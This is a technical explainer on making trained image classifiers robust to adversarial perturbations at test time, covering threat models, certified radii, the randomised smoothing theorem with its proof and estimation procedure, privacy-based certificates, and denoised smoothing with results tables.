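# Randomised smoothing, gradient-based and geometric methods for making a trained classifier robust at test time

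## What does it mean to make a trained classifier robust at test time?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled examples sets the weights, the adjustable numbers used in those steps. These networks label ordinary photographs accurately, but an adversary can usually make them return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a classifier is robust to the extent that changes this small don't make it return a wrong label.

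A defender can respond by training the network differently, which changes its weights, or by using a test-time method, which keeps the weights and changes how each image is processed. Such a method may add noise to the image, shift its pixels, or correct the numbers the network computes from it. The original network is called the base classifier, and the network with the added procedure is called the wrapped classifier.

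### Decision regions and the steps across them

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier gives every point a label. The points labelled "panda" form one decision region, possibly in many separate pieces, and the points labelled "gibbon" form another. The surface between two regions is a decision boundary, and an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that moves it across a boundary. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard illustration, in which faint noise over a picture of a panda leads a network to label it a gibbon.

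Someone who has the network can find such a step cheaply. Training relies on a gradient, which gives the change in the loss (a measure of the network's error) for a small change in each weight. The same calculus gives the change in the loss for a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single step from this information:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε a small number. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back to within the permitted distance of the original.

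Nobody has fully explained why decision boundaries run so close to ordinary images. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) offers a useful picture, in which a fragile classifier has many tiny "islands" of another label scattered through its regions. The islands take up so little space that a small random change to an image almost never lands on one, but a typical image has one nearby, which an attacker can find by searching.

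### What the attacker may do

Any statement about robustness depends on a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge. Here the attacker changes only the incoming image, not the training data or the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this an evasion attack.

Most of the literature uses one of two measures of distance. The L2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value. All the images within a distance r of x form a ball around x, which is round for L2 and a cube for L-infinity. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1.0 allows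 an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixel values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 by 8 levels each.

The two measures are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, and a common test on it allows an L-infinity change of 8/255. The allowed changes form a cube whose corners lie at an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, from the centre. A guarantee out to an L2 distance of 0.5 therefore covers less than a third of the distance to the corners.

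NIST distinguishes attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond the answers to their queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but researchers still test against white-box attackers because a defence that works only while it stays secret gives no assurance about the worst case. A white-box attacker facing a wrapped classifier also knows the added procedure, and an attack designed around that procedure is called an adaptive attack.

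The ball is a crude stand-in for "a change that a person would not notice". In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) grant that requiring robustness inside the ball is too weak in one way, since real attackers need not stay inside it, and too strong in another, since the ball lets them change every pixel. They defend it as a minimum requirement. That seems right, because a classifier that fails inside a small ball has a clear defect, although one that passes may still fail when someone rotates the image.

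### The robust radius, with a worked case

The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point that gets a different label. For a classifier F,

r*(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ with F(x′) ≠ F(x)

The distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label is strictly an infimum, since the boundary point itself may keep the old label. This distance can be computed by hand for a two-class linear classifier, which returns sign(w·x + b). The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and reports whether the total is positive or negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where the total equals zero.

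Take two input values, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the label is "positive". A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and for a given length of δ that change is largest when δ points straight along w, where its size is the length of w times the length of δ. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. To bring the score from 8 down to 0 the attacker must therefore travel at least 8/5 = 1.6, which is the general formula at work:

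r*(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero. Under L-infinity, the best attack moves both values by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight. A shift of ε lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε, so the radius is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 8/7, or about 1.14.

The same arithmetic explains how invisible changes can alter a classifier's decision when the input has many dimensions. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 1. The length of w is 1, so the L2 radius is 1. The absolute weights add up to 100, so the L-infinity radius is only 0.01, less than three brightness levels out of 255. If the attacker instead moved each value up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth of the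 shift from the directed change. Real networks are not linear, but smoothing exploits this gap between random and directed changes.

### Two accuracies with the truth between them

No such formula exists for a deep network. Mangal and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether a network keeps its label throughout a ball is an NP-complete problem, and exact methods are hard to scale to modern networks. Researchers instead use a certified radius, which is a proved lower bound on the robust radius. A certified radius of 0.4 means that no point closer than 0.4 to the input gets a different label, but the nearest point that does could be at a distance of 0.41 or 4.

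Two measures over a set of test images follow. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still labelled correctly after the tester has run a given set of attacks within distance r. The true robust accuracy, the share that would survive every possible attack within r, lies between them. An image with a valid certificate survives every attack, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the true figure. An image that survives every attack also survives the ones the tester happened to run, so the empirical figure cannot fall below it. (For smoothing, the lower bound holds up to a small chance of statistical error.)

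Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report both measures for one network on CIFAR-10. They built the network so that its outputs can change only slowly as the input changes, which makes certificates easy to compute, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network classified 81.1% of unaltered images correctly.

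| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

At the largest radius, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40.4% to 62.6%. We cannot tell from the gap alone whether the certificates are too cautious or the attacks too weak. A better attack can lower the empirical figure years after publication, but it cannot invalidate a valid certificate.

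### Why leave the weights alone?

The main alternative is adversarial training. Each training step searches the ball around each example for the perturbation with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This makes networks much harder to attack but normally gives no proof that they are robust, and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* points out that an attack not used in training may still succeed.

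One reason to avoid adversarial training is the amount of computation it requires. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, attribute most of this to the repeated search for adversarial examples. Each step of a PGD attack needs a gradient calculation through the network, so a ten-step attack adds ten of them to every training step. This forces compromises at the scale of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The experiments in *Generalist++* (2025), for example, cut the attack from ten steps to three. Test-time methods also require extra computation, and they repeat it for every image, whereas retraining is done once.

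Sometimes retraining is not an option. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that sells image classification over the internet and wants to offer a robust version without maintaining two separately validated models. It also describes a customer of that company, who can send images and read the answers but never sees the weights. This also limits the customer's choice of method, because counting votes over noisy copies of an image requires only labels, while gradient steps require the network or a substitute for it.

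Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related architecture. The average drop in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks to 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture, so the CIFAR figures are approximate. All thirty ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture, and their average drop was 8.5 points.

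The loss can be far larger for general-purpose models. CLIP, a widely used model, labels images by matching them to short text descriptions, with no training on the particular task. In the tests of *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026), CLIP's accuracy across eight datasets averaged 57.4% on unaltered images and about 0% under attack. A version adversarially fine-tuned by a method called TeCoA kept 32.3% under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 33.4%. An owner who expects few attacks may well refuse that trade-off. A test-time method at least leaves the original model available and lets the defender choose when to intervene. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) first check how much the predicted probabilities change under mild spatial alterations of the image, because they found that predictions vary more for attacked images than for clean ones.

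### Three families of method

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the incoming image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs them all through the base classifier and returns the most frequent label. In the island picture, the label of a small island gets few votes even when the image lies on it, because most of the noisy copies land outside. The margin of the vote also gives a certified radius, by a theorem that holds for any base classifier.

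A second family of methods moves the input by gradient steps before classifying it, much as an attacker would to create an adversarial image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) places such methods in the wider class of defences that optimise at test time. *AGC* (2026) describes one that runs PGD on the incoming image as a "counterattack", on the view that adversarial images have a false stability that a few steps can break. These methods generally come without a certificate, so the evidence for them comes from testing them against attacks.

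Geometric methods use the shape of the data or of the decision regions. Some assume that natural images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible images, and move a suspicious input back towards it. They can correct the pixels themselves or work in feature space, the space of the numbers that a network computes from an image before it assigns a label. *T-VSS* (2026) steers CLIP's features in this way, using a subspace, which is a flat slice of feature space. Other geometric methods calculate a minimum distance from the input to the decision boundary. For example, if there is a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, a large lead for the top label means that the boundary can't be close.

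### Whose guarantee, and of what?

When a method supplies a certificate, the certificate applies to the wrapped classifier. Salman and colleagues put a denoiser (a model that removes noise) in front of a fixed network and then apply smoothing. They state that the guarantee covers this new combination, "not the old pretrained classifier". The base classifier is as fragile as before, and anyone who can send it images directly bypasses the protection.

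The certificate also guarantees a constant label, which may not be the correct one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label. Such a classifier is useless, yet every image gets a certificate because the label never changes. They add that an adversarial image can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside a region with the wrong label.

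The value of a certificate therefore depends on what the defender knows about the attacker. Suppose attackers can move an image by at most 0.5 and the defender certifies a radius of 0.8 around the received image. The original lies within 0.5 of the received image, and therefore inside the certified ball, so the wrapped classifier gives both the same label. But if the wrapped classifier would have mislabelled the original, the certificate applies to that wrong label, and if the attacker went beyond 0.5, the inference no longer holds. On a benchmark, certified accuracy deals with the first problem by counting only correct labels. In use, the defender sees the predicted label and the radius but has no true label to check against.

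## How does randomised smoothing guarantee a radius for any classifier?

Write f for the base classifier and σ for the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that wins the vote over noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value gets an independent random change, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise, with typical changes of about half that range.

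An attacker who moves x by a perturbation δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The overlap between the old and new clouds depends only on the length of δ relative to σ, not on the number of pixels in the image. With σ = 0.5 and a shift of length 0.25, the clouds share about 80% of their probability. The base classifier f therefore receives much the same mix of images before and after the attack, so the vote can't change very much, even if f is erratic on individual images.

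### The theorem

Let pA be the probability that f gives the most frequent label on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The formula for the radius also uses the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into the corresponding z. It takes 0.5 to 0, 0.9 to 1.28, 0.99 to 2.33 and 0.999 to 3.09.

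Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label at every point closer to x, in L2 distance, than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For example, if σ is 0.5 and the top two labels get 70% and 20% of the votes, the radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.84), or about 0.34. With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The theorem holds for any classifier f, including a neural network of any size, a decision tree or a program that makes random choices. It also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. The defender needs these bounds because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a deep network.

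The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1. Gaussian noise has some chance of reaching any part of the space, so a label can have probability 1 only if f returns it almost everywhere. In that case, no perturbation can change the vote.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f returns A on noisy copies of x with probability pA > 1/2. For a fixed perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A at x + δ if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

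All we know about f is pA, so we look for the worst base classifier consistent with pA, the one that returns A least often around x + δ. If even that classifier returns A more than half the time there, so does every classifier consistent with pA, including f.

Finding it is a budgeting problem. Each point z has a density μ(z) in the cloud around x and a density ν(z) in the cloud around x + δ. We have to give the label A to a set of points whose total probability in the old cloud is pA, and we want that set to have as little probability as possible in the new cloud. The solution is to take the points with the smallest ratio ν(z)/μ(z) until the total reaches pA. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width the ratio works out to

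ν(z)/μ(z) = exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant)

The only thing about z that matters here is δ·z, which measures how far z lies in the direction of the perturbation. Points with the same ratio form flat surfaces perpendicular to δ, so the set we want is everything on the near side of one such surface. This is a half-space:

S = all z with δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(pA)

Cohen and colleagues justify this choice with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation. Suppose some other classifier also returns A with probability pA around x. Compared with S, it must omit some points inside the half-space and add points outside it with the same total probability in the old cloud. Every added point has a higher ratio than every omitted point, so the exchange can only raise the probability of A in the new cloud.

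It remains to work out how often the worst classifier returns A after the attack. Measure how far a noisy copy lies from x along the direction of δ, in units of σ. In the old cloud this distance is a standard normal variable, and it falls below Φ⁻¹(pA) with probability pA, as required. The new cloud is centred ‖δ‖/σ units closer to the surface, or past it, so the probability of A is now

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

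This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the theorem for two classes.

If σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28. A perturbation of length 0.4 is 0.8σ, and subtracting 0.8 from 1.28 leaves 0.48. Since Φ(0.48) is 0.68, class A keeps at least 68% of the vote. At length 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the certified radius is 0.64.

With more than two classes, the worst arrangement also puts the runner-up's points as far as possible in the direction of δ. The runner-up's probability can then rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ) while the leader's falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). These are equal when ‖δ‖ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is why the general formula has a factor of one half.

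### Where the bound is exact and where it is loose

R is the largest radius that can be proved from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-spaces from the proof define a base classifier that has exactly the observed pA and pB at x but makes g change its label at x + δ. Someone who knows only the two probabilities cannot rule this classifier out. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the perturbations that can be certified from the class probabilities form exactly an L2 ball.

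For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true robust radius. The linear classifier from the previous section has a score of 8, a weight vector of length 5 and a robust radius of 1.6. Noise at level σ changes its score by 5σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, so the label stays the same with probability Φ(8/(5σ)) = Φ(1.6/σ). At σ = 1 this probability is 0.945, and the theorem gives a radius of 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.945) = 1.6. At σ = 2 the probability falls to 0.788, but the radius is still 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The smoothed classifier is identical to the linear one, because the noise is symmetrical and most noisy copies of x fall on the same side of the boundary as x.

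Other base classifiers can have far larger robust radii than the theorem certifies. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f returns −1 on a short interval around zero and +1 everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, a noisy copy of the point 0 lands in the interval 46% of the time. The smoothed label at 0 is therefore +1 by a narrow majority, and the certified radius is about 0.1. But noisy copies of every other point land in the interval even less often, so g returns +1 everywhere and the true robust radius is infinite. The theorem can't certify this because pA alone doesn't show whether label −1 occupies a short interval or half the line.

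More information about f can therefore give a larger radius. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) works out one case, where the base classifier returns a score for each class instead of a single label. If the scores add up to some r below 1, the smoothed score cannot change as fast as the general theory allows. With r = 0.9 and a smoothed score of 0.8, the paper's formula limits the local rate of change to about 61% of the general limit.

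### The same radius from a limit on slope

That general limit gives a second way to understand the theorem. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If p(x) is the probability that f returns a particular label on a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this for unit noise, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves it for any σ.

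*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) contains a short proof using gradients. When x moves a tiny distance in some direction u, p changes at a rate equal to the expected value of η·u, counting only the noise draws on which f returns the label, divided by σ². For a fixed p, this rate is largest when f returns the label on exactly the draws that go furthest along u. Those draws again form a half-space, and the rate is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve. Applying Φ⁻¹ to p multiplies the rate by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the factor of φ and leaves a maximum rate of 1/σ.

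A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the top label's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The two labels can't swap order until these changes close the gap between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB), which takes a perturbation at least as long as the certified radius R.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability gives a much larger certified radius when a label has nearly all the votes. The untransformed probability changes at a rate of at most 0.4/σ, and only near p = 0.5 can it change that fast. A label with 99% of the votes loses them slowly at first, because hardly any of its cloud lies near the worst-case boundary. With two classes and σ = 0.5, the fixed limit of 0.4/σ would certify a radius of 0.61 for this label, while the transformed version certifies 1.16.

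The proof works for any function with values between 0 and 1, so this view also extends the method beyond votes. A defender can average a network's scores over the noise and use the same limit. *Feature-Space Smoothing* applies the limit to a score computed from the features of an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

An ordinary network may have an enormous Lipschitz constant that nobody can calculate exactly, but smoothing gives a known limit without inspecting the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, note two drawbacks. Evaluating the smoothed classifier takes a lot of computation because it has no explicit formula, and the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

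### Estimating the vote

Both drawbacks arise because pA and pB are defined over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, and the defender can classify only a finite number. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting a label and another, which takes more computation, for certifying a radius.

To predict a label, the procedure runs n noisy copies of the input through f and compares the vote counts of the two leading labels. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them, it abstains and returns no label. Otherwise it returns the leader. The defender chooses a failure rate α, and the chance of returning any label other than g(x) is at most α. With α = 0.001, the procedure abstains on a split of 60 votes to 30, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about twice in a thousand trials. It returns the leader on a split of 600 to 300, which a fair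 coin would almost never produce.

Certification has more steps:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the 2019 experiments, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies, 100,000 in those experiments, and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA from k and n that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If it is not, abstain.

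The samples have to be separate because the confidence bound in step 3 is valid for a label fixed in advance. The label with the most votes in a sample often leads partly by chance, so using the same votes to choose the label and estimate its probability would tend to overstate that probability. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the wrong label's true probability is at most one half, so the procedure almost always abstains.

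Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which a label with true probability p would get at least k of n votes with probability exactly α. For any smaller p, that probability would be below α. The bound uses the exact binomial distribution, so it remains valid for small samples and lopsided votes.

Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and the candidate gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes. The observed share is 0.900, with a standard error of about 0.00095. The lower bound is about three standard errors below this share, near 0.897. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so the certified radius is near 0.63, compared with 0.64 if pA were known to be 0.9. The same share from 100 votes would give a bound near 0.78 and a radius of about 0.38.

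The procedure sets pB to 1 minus the bound on pA, which gives all the remaining probability to a single rival, rather than estimating pB separately. When the other votes are scattered, this certifies a smaller radius than the theorem allows, or none at all. For example, a label with 40% of the votes and no rival above 10% would have a positive radius under the theorem, but the procedure abstains at step 4. Cohen and colleagues accepted this because, in their experiments, most of the votes that didn't go to the leader typically went to one runner-up.

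An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. The certificate covers g, which is defined by infinitely many votes, and a perturbation just inside the certified radius may reduce the top class's share to barely over one half. The label of g stays the same, but a finite number of votes often can't separate the top two classes, so the prediction procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear margin. Abstention was less of a problem on ordinary ImageNet images. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

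### From a heuristic to a proof

Majority voting over a neighbourhood was used before anyone had proved that it works. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, drew points uniformly from a small cube around the image, ran each through an existing network and returned the majority label. They got the idea from an experiment in which they altered a picture of a handwritten zero so that the network classified it as each of the other digits in turn, then sampled 10,000 points around each altered picture. For most of these pictures, the network still classified the majority of the points as zero.

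Using only unattacked images, they chose the largest cube for which voting was no less accurate than the original network. Strong attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded every time against the original network, but against the vote they succeeded less than 20% of the time on the digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

Those tests were weak by later standards. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so Cao and Gong attacked the base network and transferred the results to the voting classifier. They also tried pushing the image further in the same direction, and doubling the perturbation raised the attack's success rate on the digits to 64%. An attacker can do better by averaging the base network's gradients over many noisy copies of the image, as Cohen and colleagues later did with 1,000 copies at each step of PGD.

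Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, supplied the first proof. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one record. It requires that a small change to the database hardly alters the probabilities of the published results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised computation M is private in this sense, with parameters β and γ, if for any two images x and x′ within a chosen distance and any set T of possible outputs

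P(M(x) ∈ T) ≤ e^β · P(M(x′) ∈ T) + γ

A label's probability can then fall from pA to no less than (pA − γ)/e^β, and a rival's can rise from pB to no more than e^β·pB + γ. The label is safe within the chosen distance if

pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β)γ

Adding enough Gaussian noise to the image makes the classifier private in this sense. For a given noise level, the defender searches for the largest distance at which the condition still holds.

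This proof is valid, but its bound is loose because the privacy inequality has to cover every possible set of outputs and the calculation uses only a simplified description of the noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) proved a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Cohen and colleagues restated both earlier bounds in a common notation, so they can be compared on the same vote. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the privacy bound certifies a radius of about 0.20, the Rényi bound about 0.52 and the exact bound 0.64. The classifier and votes are the same in all three cases, so the improvement is due entirely to the proof.

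Lecuyer and colleagues also produced the first certified results for ImageNet. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, and added noise after its first layer. They then placed it in front of an existing classifier, Inception-v3, which they briefly fine-tuned. The combination certified about 60% of images at an L2 radius of 0.1 but lost 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

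### The 2019 results on ImageNet

With the exact bound, Cohen and colleagues certified much larger radii. Their base classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and they trained a separate copy on noisy images for each noise level. The theorem doesn't require this training, but an ordinary network usually mislabels heavily noisy images, which makes the vote either wrong or too close to certify a large radius. They tested 500 images with α = 0.001.

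| Noise level σ | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the finite number of votes. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on pA is slightly below 1, so the largest radius the procedure can return is about 3.8σ. That is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50.

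As the other entries show, heavier noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy without any attack falls from 67% to 44%. With 500 test images, each percentage has a standard error of up to about two points, so the difference between 49% and 46% at radius 0.5 could be due to chance.

At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images, because it uses only the labels the network outputs and does not have to analyse the network itself. These figures are historical, but the theorem and certification procedure behind them have not needed correction.

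### The privacy route on vision transformers

The exact bound made the privacy proof obsolete for Gaussian noise added to the image. However, the privacy approach also lets the defender add the noise inside the network, which the exact bound does not. Any calculation on the output of a private computation is also private, so the guarantee extends to the final label, provided that no connection bypasses the noise.

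The difficulty is that layers before the noise can amplify a perturbation. If a layer stretches a perturbation of length 0.1 into a change of length 10, the same noise no longer hides it. Training must therefore limit the layer's sensitivity, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, tested whether this works for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers (patch embedding), and then repeatedly combine information across patches (attention).

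Yan and colleagues add the noise right after the patch embedding, because standard attention has no overall limit on how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs. When they added it after the first attention block instead, accuracy on pictures of house numbers stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they used. No valid certificate was available for that placement, so the steady accuracy does not guarantee robustness. They interpret it as a sign that the model learned to absorb the noise during training.

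When noise was added after the patch embedding, accuracy depended on the type of noise. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed using either Gaussian noise or Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. On CIFAR-10, a small transformer was 92.9% accurate without noise. At the lowest noise setting, its accuracy was 84.8% with Gaussian noise but only 28.9% with Laplace noise, where guessing would give 10%. A convolutional network, the older design that Lecuyer and colleagues had used, reached 85.3% with Laplace noise.

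The limit on sensitivity caused the low accuracy, not the noise. The standard Laplace guarantee measures changes by the sum of their absolute values. The original method limits that sum with a cautious estimate that adds up far more weights than necessary in a patch embedding. This shrinks the layer's weights about 123 times more than the Gaussian rule, which limits straight-line distance, leaving the image signal at about 4% of the noise. When Yan and colleagues calculated the sum exactly, accuracy rose to 70.8%. With the Gaussian rule and the same Laplace noise, it rose to 85.5%.

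That repair invalidated the standard Laplace certificate because the network no longer met the certificate's condition. Simply converting between the two kinds of distance would have required about 111 times as much noise. Yan and colleagues instead adapted an existing privacy result to get a certificate that does not weaken as the number of values in the layer grows, but it still needs noise with a standard deviation 1.47 times that of the Gaussian version for the same privacy parameters.

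They also compared the repaired model with ordinary smoothing, using the same small transformer and the same length of training. With predictions averaged over the noise, the repaired model was 81.1% accurate and ordinary smoothing 81.6%. At an L2 radius of 0.05, the repaired model certified 51.7% of CIFAR-10 images and ordinary smoothing certified 75.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, but a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training, particularly as the privacy certificate is known to be looser. In these results, the privacy route has no advantage for a defender who wants an L2 radius and can add noise to the image.

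## How can smoothing work on a classifier never trained on noise?

Smoothing can be applied to any base classifier, but a large certified radius requires a nearly unanimous vote. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires about 97.7% of the votes, and an ordinary network trained on clean photographs falls far short of this. Salman and colleagues applied smoothing directly to a standard ResNet-50 and certified only 4% of ImageNet images at that radius. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed standard ResNet-110 labelled about 10% of images correctly even without an attack, which is no better than guessing.

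A defender can keep an existing classifier and denoise each noisy copy of the input before classifying it, instead of training a new network for each noise level as Cohen and colleagues did.

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy through a denoiser D and then through the fixed classifier f. The wrapped classifier returns the winner of the vote:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(D(x + η)) = c)

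The theorem applies unchanged, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. A poor denoiser makes the votes less consistent and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid. It also holds against an attacker who knows every weight in the denoiser.

The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the adversarial perturbation, and Salman and colleagues note that stronger attacks broke those defences. In denoised smoothing, the perturbation may well remain after denoising, but the certificate doesn't depend on removing it.

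### Training the denoiser to keep the label

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses. The mean squared error, the usual loss for image restoration, measures how far the denoised image is from the original:

L_MSE = the average of ‖D(x + η) − x‖²

The stability loss ignores the pixels and penalises a change of label:

L_stab = the average of CE(F(D(x + η)), f(x))

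Here f(x) is the label that the classifier gives the clean image, F gives the classifier's probability for each label, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when F assigns f(x) a high probability. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the denoiser learns. Neither loss requires human labels, since the classifier supplies the target for the stability loss.

Denoisers trained with a stability loss gave better certificates than those trained with squared error, even though their images looked worse. One denoised image of an elephant, for example, had strange artefacts. Squared error penalises a mistake in the background as heavily as an equal mistake on the elephant, while the stability loss penalises only mistakes that affect the label. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues lacked the resources to train with the stability loss from the start, so they trained with squared error and then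 fine-tuned with the stability loss.

The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier, which customers of an online service cannot obtain. For this black-box case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other classifiers, called surrogates, and then attached it to the target. The table compares certified accuracies with and without access to the target's gradients to those from Cohen and colleagues' training on noise.

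| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| With denoiser, black-box | 31% | 12% | 45% | 20% |
| With denoiser, white-box | 33% | 14% | 56% | 41% |
| Network trained on noise | 52% | 39% | 59% | 45% |

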